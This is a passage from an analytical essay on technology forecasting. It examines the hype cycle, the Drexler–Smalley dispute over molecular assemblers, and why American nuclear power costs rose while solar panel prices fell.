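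A forecaster can also get a decent score while missing every important prediction. Kurzweil's few strict successes included the predictions that no economic collapse would stop growth and that cochlear implants, which restore some hearing, would be in wide use by 2019. Neither prediction depended on his theory that technological progress keeps accelerating. The relevant base rate for a forecast of a large change is how often other forecasts of large changes come true, but the scorings contain too few of those to estimate it reliably. Karnofsky mentions two further studies with overall accuracy of 76 and 37 per cent, but these figures can't be meaningfully compared without knowing how hard the predictions were.

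### The hype cycle

Supporters of a disappointing technology often reply that disappointment is a normal stage. They usually cite the hype cycle, a chart that the research firm Gartner has published every year since 1995. In Gartner's description, a breakthrough or product launch attracts attention, and expectations peak above what the evidence justifies. Early users then report poor performance and low returns, and interest sinks into a "trough of disillusionment". Eventually users work out what the technology is good for, and it goes mainstream. Gartner says the whole process often takes three to five years, though some innovations "fall off along the way".

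Britain's railways followed this path in the 19th century. Investors, including Charles Darwin, bought shares in a bubble that then burst, and the railway companies used the money they had raised to build the network. The internet followed a similar path after the crash of 2000. The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) gives both examples, then combines Gartner's charts with its own calculations to test whether such cases are typical.

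The Economist found that perhaps a fifth of technologies went from excitement through disappointment to widespread use. Of those that reached the disappointment stage, six in ten did not recover.

If both figures describe the same set of technologies, and recovery means widespread use, then 20 out of 100 technologies completed the cycle, and those 20 were 40 per cent of the ones that entered the trough. About 50 therefore entered it, and 30 stayed there. The other 50 or so had no trough, either because they spread steadily or because they had not reached that stage. On these numbers, a technology in the trough has about a 40 per cent chance of coming out. That is much lower than the near certainty people imply when they cite the cycle, but far too high to treat disappointment as proof of failure.

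The 40 per cent figure is rough. The Economist's article does not report the sample size or how long each technology had to recover. A technology that entered the trough a year before the count would count as a failure even if it succeeded later, so the true recovery rate could be higher. Gartner also chose which technologies to put on its charts, mostly from information technology and business, and the rate may differ for power stations or aircraft.

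*Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Truong, 2025) cites a 2020 study by Kaivo-Oja of 151 emerging technologies as showing that most pass through all five stages before they win wide acceptance. That is hard to reconcile with The Economist's figure of one in five. How much weight the study deserves depends largely on where its positions on the curve came from. Gartner's analysts place each technology on a curve whose shape they have already drawn, so a study that relied on their placements would find the curve whether or not technologies follow it. Data from outside Gartner's charts would provide a better test.

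In *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, Steinert and Leifer (2010) tested Gartner's hype cycle. They examined 46 technologies on its energy and utilities charts from 2003 to 2009, then compared three of them (tidal power, solar panels and a way of turning coal into gas before burning it) with counts of news articles and internet searches. They strongly criticised Gartner's method and urged the firm to base its charts on a mathematical model with measurable quantities. Three technologies in one industry are too few to refute the cycle in general, but the burden of proof should fall on Gartner, because it sells the charts as a guide to investment.

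In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), the technology investor Michael Mullany reviewed two decades of Gartner's hype cycle charts. The technologies on the first chart, from 1995, fared very differently. Object-oriented programming, a way of organising software, became so common that people stopped remarking on it. "Emergent computing" vanished. Speech recognition seemed nearly ready but took decades longer. Mullany's firm, Icon Ventures, described how well Gartner's predictions had held up as "Not that well", and Mullany called an alarming number of the trends "flashes in the pan".

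The hype cycle is often an apt description, but it has a serious weakness as a forecast because it fits every outcome. A technology can either recover or fall off along the way, and both are treated as consistent with the cycle. The chart therefore doesn't help someone predict whether a technology now in the trough will recover.

### Why public forecasts run high

Sociologists who study expectations in science and technology, such as Harro van Lente and Mads Borup, examine how forecasts help the people who make them. A new technology has few or no customers, so its promoters have little except promises to offer investors, officials and journalists, and they compete with other promoters for the same money and attention. A team that says its material might improve some coatings in 15 years will usually lose to one that promises a new industry within 10 years.

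Once a funder accepts a promise, officials write targets based on it, universities hire people to meet those targets, and other companies make plans that assume success. The promoters then have to show progress or lose their funding, and anyone who admits that the original forecast was too high hurts everyone who relied on it. For example, the agency that published the trillion-dollar nanotechnology forecast later helped pay for the survey that reported that it had come true.

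Public forecasts can be too high even when nobody exaggerates. Suppose ten teams honestly estimate the future market for their technologies, and each market will in fact reach $1 billion. Their estimates range from $500 million to $1.5 billion and are right on average. If the funder backs the team with the highest estimate and newspapers repeat its number, the public hears a forecast that is 50 per cent too high.

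Financial markets make this worse. Funk (2019), in *What's Behind Technological Hype*, blames large losses among American venture capital investors on extreme hype and on too many people willing to believe it. In a boom, people take each price rise as further evidence that prices will keep rising, and the media, helped by the financial sector, supply plausible reasons.

Inflated expectations can still do some good. When suppliers and users of a technology are each waiting for the other to invest, a forecast that both believe can get them to invest together. The telecoms firms that laid too much fibre-optic cable in the 1990s left behind the infrastructure for today's internet. So promoters' motive to exaggerate is a reason to discount their forecast, but weak evidence that the technology will fail.

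### Technologies that experts underrated

Some of the most successful technologies attracted too little attention. According to the summary of Mullany's review in *Worth Reading* (2020), nobody noticed major technologies even as they were becoming mainstream. The Economist cites cloud computing, in which firms rent computing power over the internet, as a technology that went from nothing to very wide use without euphoria or a bust.

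People with excellent information can underestimate a new technology. In 2007 Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win a significant share of the market. A decade earlier, Microsoft's executives had correctly predicted in detailed internal memos how the web browser could become more important than the operating systems the company sold. Some forecasts of AI progress have also proved too low.

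Sceptics' forecasts rarely get the scrutiny that futurists' do, and a high success rate can overstate their skill. The economist Bryan Caplan has reported winning all 23 of his settled public bets, mostly by taking the cautious side against people who made rash claims. That takes good judgement, but this method will almost never identify a great change before it is obvious. If one in ten promised transformations happens, a person who dismisses all of them will be right nine times out of ten but will miss changes as important as electricity.

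## Checking whether a technical route exists: molecular assemblers

The boldest forecasts about nanotechnology depended on the molecular assembler, a machine that would build products by guiding chemical reactions to exact positions. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, made the idea famous in 1986. In the forty years since, nobody has built an assembler or shown that the laws of physics forbid it. For most of that time, people argued publicly about whether assemblers were possible and spent much less effort on how to get from existing tools to one.

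### From living cells to cheap factories

*Engines of Creation* (Drexler, 1986) starts with living cells, which already contain molecular machines. A ribosome joins amino acids into a protein in the order given by a strand of RNA. Some bacteria swim by turning a corkscrew-shaped propeller with a reversible motor. Biochemists had taken ribosomes apart into more than fifty molecules, mixed the pieces in a test tube and got working ribosomes back, so these machines do not depend on anything unique to living things.

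The next step is to design new proteins. By 1986 genetic engineers could make bacteria produce chosen proteins, including human insulin, but they could not predict how a new protein would fold, which determines what it does. Drexler thought engineers could get around this by choosing sequences that fold predictably. Natural proteins can be harder to predict because they only have to fold correctly.

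Proteins make poor building materials because they stop working when they dry out, freeze or get hot. Drexler therefore expected engineers to use protein machines to build tougher ones. A protein machine would grip a large molecule, press a small reactive molecule against a chosen spot until the two bonded, and repeat this with more pieces to make tiny solid parts of metal, ceramic or diamond. Engineers would turn those parts into assemblers, which could work in acid or a vacuum and "bond atoms together in virtually any stable pattern". But *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical survey of machines that copy themselves, quotes his statement that assemblers could not build everything that could exist.

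Finally, assemblers could build more assemblers. The whole economic case depends on this because atoms are tiny. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> of them. A device that added a million atoms a second, roughly the speed Drexler later claimed for his designs, would need about 1.6 billion years to make one gram. Making a gram in a day would take nearly 600 billion devices. If each device consists of a billion atoms and can copy itself, a copy takes 1,000 seconds. If every copy makes further copies, 40 doublings produce more than a trillion devices in about 11 hours.

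*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* predicts that self-copying would cut the cost per pound of most manufactured goods to that of goods people already produce this way, such as crops and timber, which are cheap partly because plants grow and multiply by themselves.

In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler developed the idea into a technical proposal, with chapters on heat, friction, radiation damage, misplaced atoms and manufacturing costs. He also worked backwards in stages from a finished factory to the chemistry available at the time. The early machines would work in liquid, and only later ones would operate in an inert environment and build with diamond-like materials.

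Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing* notes that later studies favoured desktop factories over microscopic machines that copy themselves. In such a factory, small devices would make blocks, larger devices would join the blocks, and still larger ones would join the results. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes an example in which robots assemble a car from a thousand pieces, smaller robots make each piece from a thousand smaller ones, and so on down to molecules. This takes only ten levels, because a thousand to the tenth power is 10<sup>30</sup>, which is more than the number of atoms in a car.

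The argument for molecular assemblers is strongest at its first step, because cells prove that soft machines can build proteins in water. Drexler's critics concentrated on the difference between that and rigid machines building diamond in a vacuum, which the existence of cells doesn't prove possible.

### Fat fingers, sticky fingers and water

The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering cage-shaped carbon molecules. He had entered nanotechnology after reading Drexler's book, and he campaigned for a national research programme in the field. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he raised two objections to assemblers.

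He called the first objection "fat fingers". To control a reaction fully, a machine would have to hold every atom involved, which would take many fingers. Those fingers would also be made of atoms, and *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s* quotes him as saying "there just isn't enough room" for them in a space about a nanometre across. His "sticky fingers" objection was that the atoms in the fingers would bond to whatever they were moving, so the machine couldn't let go.

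Drexler replied in an open letter that he had never proposed such fingers. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presents that letter and the three that followed. Drexler pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes carry out precise reactions without a finger for each atom, because the atoms in a reacting molecule stay attached to their neighbours. A machine therefore only has to position the molecule. This is a good answer to the objection as Smalley first stated it, since any argument against assemblers that also rules out ribosomes must be wrong.

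Smalley accepted that a machine with enzyme-like tools could do precise chemistry, but questioned what it could make. Enzymes work only in water, he wrote, so they cannot build anything that is unstable in water. Living things make wood and bone but not steel, copper, titanium or crystals of silicon. An assembler that needed water would have the same limits, and one that worked without it would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, publicised Smalley's remark about enzymes as agreement, but he had made it to introduce a different objection.

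Drexler then explained that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and mechanical arms would bring molecules together, and chemical groups fixed beside the reacting ones would reproduce the useful effects of a solvent. Keeping molecules apart until they were meant to react would prevent most unwanted reactions. He expected the method to work reliably about a million times a second and to make a vast range of products, including metals, semiconductors and diamond.

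In his last letter, Smalley compared building molecules with a mechanical arm to making two people fall in love by pushing them together. An arm that pushes two molecules together will cause a reaction, he wrote, but usually not the intended one. For the intended reaction, the atoms have to move along a particular path, and the arm controls only a few of the many ways they can move. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

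Drexler did not answer that point. The magazine printed a diagram of one proposed reaction, in which a device presses a carbon-bearing molecule onto another, twists it by 90 degrees and pulls away, leaving carbon behind. But he never showed that enough such reactions would work to build a factory. He referred readers to *Nanosystems* and said that its analysis had withstood a decade of scrutiny, which is weak support for a design nobody has tested in a laboratory. He had also cited enzymes as evidence that assemblers were possible, but the factories he described worked quite differently from enzymes.

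Smalley's argument had gaps too. He did not identify an error in the calculations in *Nanosystems*, or explain why fixed chemical groups could not do what water does for an enzyme. His claim about water was also too sweeping. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) points out that the protein complex that makes oxygen in photosynthesis does not operate in a watery environment. He also confused an unsolved problem with an impossible one when he took Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy as a tacit admission that the idea couldn't work.

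Both men had concerns beyond the chemistry. Smalley feared that stories about runaway nanobots would cost the field public support, and he ended by accusing Drexler of scaring children. Drexler thought that false reassurance would leave the United States unprepared for a dangerous technology. In his open letter, he quoted a remark of Smalley's that has proved fairly accurate about both men: scientists who say something is possible usually underestimate how long it will take, while those who say it is impossible are usually wrong.

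Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* takes a position between the two, arguing that Drexler's approach probably breaks no physical law but is the least likely way to build useful nanoscale machines. At that scale, moving molecules constantly shake every part, which makes close tolerances hard to achieve, and surfaces tend to stick together. Cells make use of the shaking and stickiness, but rigid machines would have to overcome them.

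MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* gives the advocates' answer, which is to build the arms from diamond to make them extremely stiff. This is circular, because engineers would already need such precise arms to build the diamond parts. Drexler planned to avoid this problem by starting with protein machines in liquid, so his route depended heavily on those intermediate stages.

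### The 2006 review

In 2003 Congress ordered a study of whether molecular self-assembly could work as a manufacturing method. In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves into a structure without a machine to place them, as water molecules do when they freeze. A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, reported in 2006 that self-assembly was clearly feasible for materials and moderately complex devices, since manufacturers were already using it for both.

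Complicated products are harder to make because simple self-assembly has no way of correcting mistakes. If each join between parts goes wrong with probability *p*, the chance that an object with *N* joins is perfect is (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. With an error rate of one per million joins, an object with a million joins is perfect about 37 per cent of the time. With ten million joins, only about one object in 22,000 is perfect. Cells reduce errors by correcting them. Drexler cites DNA-copying machinery that makes less than one error in 100 billion operations because its enzymes proofread the copy. An assembler would need similar error correction, or products that still worked with some atoms out of place.

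The committee went beyond its instructions to consider factories that would place molecules one by one. Drexler's arguments used accepted science, but experimenters had not demonstrated many of the key ideas. A computer model can show that a structure would be stable once built, but not how to build it. The committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions such factories could carry out, or their speed, error rate or energy efficiency.

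The committee compared this work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets and to studies of "space elevators" that would climb a cable into orbit. Rockets reached orbit 54 years later, but no space elevator has been built. Careful theory alone therefore cannot distinguish a technology that is decades away from one that may never arrive. In *The Potential of Nanotechnology for Molecular Manufacturing*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Nelson and Shipbaugh likewise thought that much more research was needed before anyone could judge the long-term prospects realistically.

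The committee recommended funding researchers who could test the theory with experiments. The advice was sensible, but it offered little to people whose designs required tools that did not yet exist.

### What experimenters have built

In 1989 Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer at IBM spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms on a nickel surface. They dragged the atoms into place with the extremely sharp metal tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope. According to *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s*, the work took 22 hours at 4 degrees above absolute zero. That is about 38 minutes per atom, more than two billion times slower than a million atoms a second. This was a first demonstration, done by hand, so the speed could improve. A more serious limitation is that xenon atoms only rest loosely on a surface, whereas a useful product needs strong chemical bonds.

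Later experiments did make and break strong bonds. The National Research Council describes how Hla and colleagues used a microscope tip in 2000 to carry out every step of a simple organic reaction. In the 1990s Joseph Lyding's group at the University of Illinois covered silicon with a single layer of hydrogen atoms and removed chosen ones with an electric current from the tip. Unlike IBM's letters, the pattern survived at room temperature. By 2004 researchers in Australia had used this method to put single phosphorus atoms at chosen places in a silicon crystal, and in 2012 Michelle Simmons's group there announced a transistor whose working part was one phosphorus atom.

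Researchers who let molecules assemble themselves have made larger and more varied structures. Nadrian Seeman at New York University pioneered building with DNA. In 2006 Paul Rothemund at the California Institute of Technology folded long DNA strands into chosen shapes about 100 nanometres across, using short strands to staple them in place. Protein design, the first stage of Drexler's plan, has also succeeded. In 2008 biochemists reported enzymes designed on computers, and David Baker received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the other half for an AI system that predicts how proteins fold, the problem that had discouraged some biochemists in 1986.

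Most of this work uses soft molecules in water, which fits the arguments made by Smalley and in Physics World. It could still lead to the hard machines that Drexler described, but nobody has yet used designed proteins to build a programmable machine that makes diamond or ceramic parts. Microscope tips can place single atoms, but only slowly and in a small number of reactions on very clean, flat surfaces. DNA and proteins assemble themselves in enormous numbers, but they cannot produce nearly the range of materials in a car or a computer. An assembler would need the precision of microscope tips and the output of self-assembly, and it would have to work with far more materials than either method can.

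### Products that paid for the next step

Chipmakers reached the nanometre scale from the opposite direction. In lithography, they project a pattern of light onto silicon coated with a light-sensitive film, then etch the pattern into the silicon. By 2006, according to the National Research Council, factories were routinely making circuits with wires 90 nanometres wide. Manufacturers were equipping the first 65-nanometre factories and developing processes for 45 and 32 nanometres.

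Sales of each generation of chips helped pay for the next. Customers wanted faster computers or, in an example from Physics World, portable music players that held more songs, whether or not they cared about nanotechnology. Drexler's approach had neither this economic pressure nor an existing industry's experience behind it.

Suppose a technology requires five stages, each of which costs $1 billion and has an even chance of success, and its funders stop after the first failure. They should expect to spend about $1.9 billion for a 1 in 32 chance of completing all five stages. If only the finished machine earns anything, it must be worth at least $62 billion to justify starting. If every completed stage produces something worth $2 billion, each stage's expected return equals its cost, so funders can justify each stage without expecting the final machine to be built.

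Drexler saw the importance of this and thought assemblers would pass the test, writing that each step would "bring immediate rewards". One of his examples was a diamond fibre more than fifty times as strong as the same weight of aluminium, which aerospace companies would buy by the ton. But making the fibre required an enzyme-like machine that could add carbon atoms layer by layer, and no such machine was for sale.

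The stages before that did make money. Eli Lilly was already selling insulin from engineered bacteria when the book came out, and protein engineering has become a large industry. But people who buy insulin want better medicines rather than a protein that can hold a molecule steady for construction work, so the profits paid for improvements that mostly didn't lead toward assemblers. There was no product to sell at the stage where soft machines were supposed to start making hard ones.

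Lithography only partly overcame the obstacle. The committee calculated that if the smallest features had kept halving every five years, factories would have been working at the scale of atoms about 40 years later. Eight halvings of 90 nanometres give about 0.35 nanometres, the width of an atom or two. But silicon transistors stop working before they get that small, so their sales could not have funded the progress all the way to that scale. Lithography also only makes patterns on flat surfaces, which falls far short of being able to build almost any object.

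### Whether Drexler's programme lost its funding

Some of Drexler's supporters blame those who controlled the funding. The New Atlantis (2004), an American magazine, claimed that politicians who voted to fund nanotechnology thought they were investing in his vision, not in stain-resistant clothing. Another of its articles complained that virtually all the federal money had gone to "far more mundane" research.

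The complaint has some merit. Foresight Institute's *The nanotechnology we were promised* says that the National Nanotechnology Initiative "actively excluded" molecular manufacturing, Drexler's later name for his goal. According to the essay, a thousandth of the initiative's budget, or about $1 million a year, would have paid for a thorough feasibility study. That was little to spend for better evidence about a machine that might transform manufacturing and warfare.

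The essay also considers what spending $1 billion a year from 1989 could have achieved. It revives the physicist Richard Feynman's 1959 proposal for machine tools that build copies of themselves at a quarter of the size, which then build still smaller copies. Five such reductions would bridge the gap between a motor that an engineer made in 1960, with a radius of 195 micrometres, and one designed in *Nanosystems*, with a radius of 195 nanometres. Assuming four years for each reduction and 1,000 small teams, the essay gives at least a 50 per cent chance of success within two decades.

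This plan handles the problem of missing steps better than Drexler's does, because each set of smaller tools might find buyers. But the essay cites no experiment supporting the 50 per cent figure, and friction and sticking get worse as parts shrink. The essay's main explanation for the unfulfilled promises is that "there really hasn't been a plan at all".

Lack of American funding is also a poor explanation for why nobody has built an assembler in forty years. The initiative began work 15 years after *Engines of Creation* appeared, and any of the other countries with nanotechnology programmes could have backed the idea. Drexler had predicted that competition would drive the technology forward whether or not people wanted it, unless worldwide destruction or controls prevented this. If unsympathetic officials in Washington were enough to stop it, he overestimated that competition.

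Molecular assemblers lacked funding partly because there were no intermediate products to sell along the way. A technology that earns nothing for decades depends on its funders' goodwill. Chipmakers could sell each generation of chips, so they could keep shrinking transistors without persuading a committee that atomic precision was possible.

### Early forecasts of assemblers

In 1986 Drexler, later known for his AI safety research at the University of Oxford, wrote that these developments would "sweep the world within ten to fifty years". That range runs from 1996 to 2036, so his forecast has not strictly failed, but it was too wide to be much help to anyone deciding when to prepare.

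Other forecasters were more specific. Mihail Roco of the National Science Foundation told the National Research Council's committee to expect products based on molecular nanosystems, in which each molecule has a specific structure and role, around 2015. This category is broader than assemblers, and some drug-delivery particles might qualify. Kurzweil (2003) predicted in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* that by the 2020s molecular assembly would provide tools to combat poverty, clean up the environment and overcome disease. There is no sign of this with about three years of the decade left.

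Forecasts about the first stage were also too optimistic, though much closer to correct. Drexler quotes William Rastetter of the biotechnology company Genentech, who asked whether designing enzymes from scratch was ten or fifteen years away and answered, "Perhaps not that long." Designing them took at least 22 years after *Engines of Creation* was published, even though the field had money, laboratories and customers. For assemblers to arrive by 2036, engineers would have to complete all the remaining stages in less than half that time.

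## Checking whether costs fall as more is built: nuclear and solar power

Nuclear power had a technical route, which molecular assemblers lacked. An experimental reactor in Idaho generated electricity in 1951, and a power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, reached full power in 1957. Still, nobody knew how much the electricity would cost. The industry expected reactors to get cheaper as it built more of them, but in the United States they became far more expensive. The price of solar panels, by contrast, has fallen by about a quarter each time cumulative production doubled.

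### The learning curve

Economists describe this kind of decline with a learning curve:

C(x) = C<sub>1</sub> · x<sup>−b</sup>

Here C<sub>1</sub> is the cost of the first unit, x is the number of units made so far, C(x) is the cost of the latest one, and b sets how fast costs fall. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2<sup>−b</sup>, so the learning rate, the fraction by which cost falls with each doubling, is 1 − 2<sup>−b</sup>.

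At a learning rate of 20 per cent, b is about 0.32. If the first unit costs $100, the second costs $80, the fourth $64 and the eighth about $51. After ten doublings, the 1,024th unit costs about $11. At a learning rate of 5 per cent, it would cost about $60.

Each doubling also takes more units than the last. The first ten take about a thousand units, but the next ten take about a million, so a product with a small market soon can't sell enough units to double again.

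The formula describes how costs changed, but not why. Research spending, factory size and experience in other industries all rise over time along with cumulative output, so some of the improvement that the curve attributes to production may have come from them. Lower prices also increase sales, so part of the relationship reflects lower costs raising output. A government that subsidises a product to make it cheaper is assuming that production itself causes most of the fall in costs.

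### "Too cheap to meter"

In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power. Its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told science writers at a dinner that year to expect that "our children" would have electricity "too cheap to meter", and critics have quoted the phrase against the industry ever since.

*Too Cheap to Meter*, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and written by its historian Thomas Wellock, finds nothing in Strauss's papers to support the industry's defenders, who say he meant fusion rather than fission. Fusion joins light atoms, while fission splits heavy ones and powers every nuclear plant in use. Strauss did champion a fusion programme, which he could not have named in the speech because it was still secret. But his staff's suggestions for the speech concerned the civilian reactor programme. When reporters asked him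 a few days later about commercial power from "atomic piles", an early name for fission reactors, he repeated the prediction and said the day might be "close at hand". When he revealed the fusion programme in 1955, he called fusion power a very long-range prospect.

Wellock's case for fission is convincing. He adds that Strauss had told the audience his predictions were personal, and that electricity companies disliked the phrase. The president of a Cleveland electricity company called the idea a myth because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. Nuclear fuel did turn out to be cheap, but customers also had to pay for the power station.

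### Thirteen plants at a fixed price

In the early 1960s, utilities were unwilling to risk building large reactors, and small ones could not compete with coal. *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (Montgomery and Quirk, 1978) describes how two manufacturers persuaded utilities to order reactors by offering fixed prices. In December 1963, General Electric agreed to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $132 per kilowatt of capacity, when coal plants cost $110 to $160. Westinghouse made similar offers, and the two companies sold 13 plants this way by mid-1966. Orders for reactors of all kinds rose from 7 in 1965 to 21 in 1966 and 31 in 1967.

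By one account, General Electric was relying on the learning curve. Its engineers expected to lose money on Oyster Creek but thought that savings on two more plants would let the company break even. At a 20 per cent learning rate, three plants cost about 2.5 times as much as the first alone, so a company could price each one 17 per cent below the first plant's cost and still break even.

The discount turned out to be much larger. Utilities reported paying about $1.25 billion for the 13 plants, while a later government model put the cost of building them at $2.33 billion. Montgomery and Quirk treat the difference as at best an educated guess at the companies' losses, although company executives also put the combined losses at around $1 billion. Montgomery and Quirk doubt that the companies planned to lose that much, because labour and licensing costs rose sharply only after 1966, when the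 companies had stopped making fixed-price offers.

The fixed prices misled later buyers, who had to pay for any overruns themselves. Their plants came into service six to eight years later at two to three times the fixed prices.

Manufacturers also had little time to learn from one plant before they designed the next. According to Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power*, the typical order grew from 500 to 800 megawatts while the largest plant in service produced 200. By the time the 436-megawatt San Onofre plant in California reached full power in December 1967, customers had ordered units of nearly 1,100 megawatts.

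### The forecast for 2000

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission forecast that the United States would have between 825 and 1,500 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, according to Gielecki and Hewlett's *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*. A large reactor provides about one gigawatt. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences reports that actual capacity in 2000 was 98 gigawatts, less than an eighth of the lowest figure in the forecast.

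Expectations for nuclear power had mostly collapsed before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in which a reactor core in Pennsylvania partly melted, so the accident can't explain most of the decline. In 1975, officials cut their low forecast for 2000 from 850 to 625 gigawatts, according to a report from the government laboratory at Oak Ridge (ORNL). Congress's auditor, the GAO, gives a projection of 340 gigawatts based on government expectations just before the accident. By then, forecasts had already fallen two-thirds of the way from the low forecast of 1972 to what the country eventually built. Utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and ordered no more after that.

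Part of the forecast's error came from slower growth in demand for electricity. *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter of a 1984 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, shows that demand grew by 7.1 per cent a year from 1960 to 1972 but only 2.6 per cent a year from 1973 to 1982. From 1972 to 2000, the faster rate would have multiplied demand nearly sevenfold, while the slower one would have doubled it. The forecast would therefore have been much too high even if reactors had cost what the industry expected.

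Slow demand hurt coal plants too, but utilities cancelled more than 100 nuclear units between 1972 and 1983, over twice the number of coal units they cancelled. According to the chapter, cost was the biggest reason for the difference. After inflation, nuclear plants due for completion in the 1980s cost more than five times as much as those completed in 1971, while the cost of coal plants roughly tripled.

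### Why later reactors cost more

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, measured the learning rate for 107 American plants, adjusting for inflation and excluding interest. They found a rate of minus 115 per cent, meaning that the cost of a plant rose to about 2.15 times its previous level with each doubling of the country's nuclear capacity. Published projections assumed that costs would fall by 1 to 10 per cent per doubling.

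An average across all plants could hide savings on particular designs, so the researchers looked separately at the four standard designs with more than 8 gigawatts installed. According to one industry guideline, costs should fall by 6 per cent per doubling beyond that point, but they rose for all four designs. The first plant built was the cheapest for three of the designs and among the cheapest for the fourth. Plants with the same reactor differed in other ways, which may explain some of the increase.

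Eash-Gates and colleagues divided the cost of one Westinghouse design into 61 categories. "Soft" costs, such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72 per cent of the increase in cost between 1976 and 1987.

They then studied the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete structure around a reactor, whose construction cost more than doubled from 1976 to 2017. In the first 11 years, the cost rose mainly because crews installed less material per hour of work. The rate fell by 40 per cent for steel and 50 per cent for concrete, far more than in American construction generally. Interviews from the period suggest why. Skilled workers were unproductive for 75 per cent of their scheduled hours, mainly because they lacked materials or tools, worked in overcrowded areas or had to wait for other crews.

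After 1987 the main cause of rising costs was a new design, Westinghouse's AP1000, which relies on natural air flow to cool the reactor in an emergency. This cooling method required separating the steel shell from the concrete around it, and the shell had to be five times as thick to stand alone. At the two American sites that used this design, crews installed steel three to four times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed, and concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly. The owners of one site, VC Summer in South Carolina, abandoned the project in 2017 after spending $9 billion.

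The containment building made up only 3 to 4 per cent of a plant's total cost in 1976 and 1987, so each cause may have mattered more or less in the rest of the plant. But the low productivity affected work across the site.

### How much regulation contributed

Those who blame regulation have a good deal of evidence. The Office of Technology Assessment's chapter describes steel supports that cost two to three times as much on a nuclear site as supports of the same quality elsewhere, almost entirely because of quality-control procedures. Manual labour rose from 3.5 hours per kilowatt for a plant started in 1967 to 21.6 hours for plants due between 1982 and 1985. One company counted 145 new regulations in the 1970s, and builders often had to change half-finished plants.

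Montgomery and Quirk conclude that shortages of labour, equipment and licensing staff caused most of the increase before 1970. They think the main cause after that was stricter licensing, with environmental reviews and tougher safety standards that opponents of the plants had helped bring about.

Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute about 30 per cent of the increase in the containment building's cost to safety staff and inspections interfering with construction. Regulation probably accounted for more than that, because they couldn't separate safety from the other reasons for redesigning the building, or fully trace why productivity fell. Some of the extra spending made plants safer. After Three Mile Island, a presidential commission found that the regulator had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety.

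Regulation alone cannot explain why costs varied so much among American nuclear plants under the same federal rules. In 1982 dollars, Duke Power's McGuire plant cost about $840 per kilowatt, while the estimate for Long Island Lighting's Shoreham plant was about $3,500. Local wages and delays explain some of the difference, but so does experience. Among plants then under construction, expected cost fell by 8 to 10 per cent for each site where the utility had built before. Some companies were therefore learning to build more cheaply even while the industry's average cost rose.

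Results from other countries are mixed. Research reviewed by Eash-Gates and colleagues found that costs fell in France when the same firm built several plants of one model, though another study found that French costs rose over the whole programme. Japan's costs were stable from 1980 to 2011. China, Japan and South Korea have built reactors faster than the world median, but independently verified figures for their costs are scarce. The rise in American costs was therefore not inevitable, although most studies of nuclear construction have found rising costs.

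### Solar panels

The ITRPV (2026), an annual industry roadmap from the German engineering association VDMA, reports a learning rate of 26 per cent for solar panels from 1976 to 2025, meaning that the inflation-adjusted price fell by an average of 26 per cent each time cumulative shipments doubled. Cumulative shipments doubled ten times between the end of 2003 and the end of 2025, from 3.1 to 3,178 gigawatts. At that learning rate, ten doublings would cut the price to about 5 per cent of its starting level. At the end of 2025, the average panel sold for $0.09 per watt.

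These are prices, however, and manufacturers in a glut may sell panels for less than they cost to make. Factories could have produced about 1,460 gigawatts of panels in 2025 but shipped only 706. Prices fell by 50 per cent in 2023, according to pv magazine's *ITRPV says solar module prices fell 50% in 2023* (2024). They rose by about 9 per cent in 2025 after the Chinese government intervened in the market. The prices of General Electric's fixed-price reactors were misleading for a similar reason, and the falling price of AI use may be too. But a few unusual years make little difference to a rate measured over half a century, and the estimate has moved only from 24.9 to 26 per cent since 2023.

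Cheaper panels now make less difference to the cost of solar power. *Snapshot of photovoltaics* (Jäger-Waldau, 2026) reports that the world invested $436 billion in solar power in 2025 and installed 697 gigawatts, or about $0.63 per watt. The panel accounts for only $0.09 of that, about a seventh, and the rest includes mounting, wiring, labour and grid connections. Those other costs are falling too. Investment was 11.5 per cent lower than in 2024 while installations were 15 per cent higher, so average spending per watt fell by roughly 23 per cent.

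A typical solar plant with fixed panels could generate electricity for about $36 per megawatt-hour at the end of 2025, and plants in China could do so for less than $30. Storing 30 per cent of the output in batteries would add about $22.

A gigawatt of solar panels produces much less electricity than a gigawatt of reactors because panels need daylight. American reactors generated about 6.2 terawatt-hours per gigawatt in 1993, while Jäger-Waldau's figures for Africa imply at most 1.6 for solar. At that ratio, the panels installed worldwide in 2025 would produce as much electricity as 180 gigawatts of reactors. Most panels are in less sunny places, so they produce less than that, but their output is probably still comparable to that of the American nuclear fleet.

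### Factories and building sites

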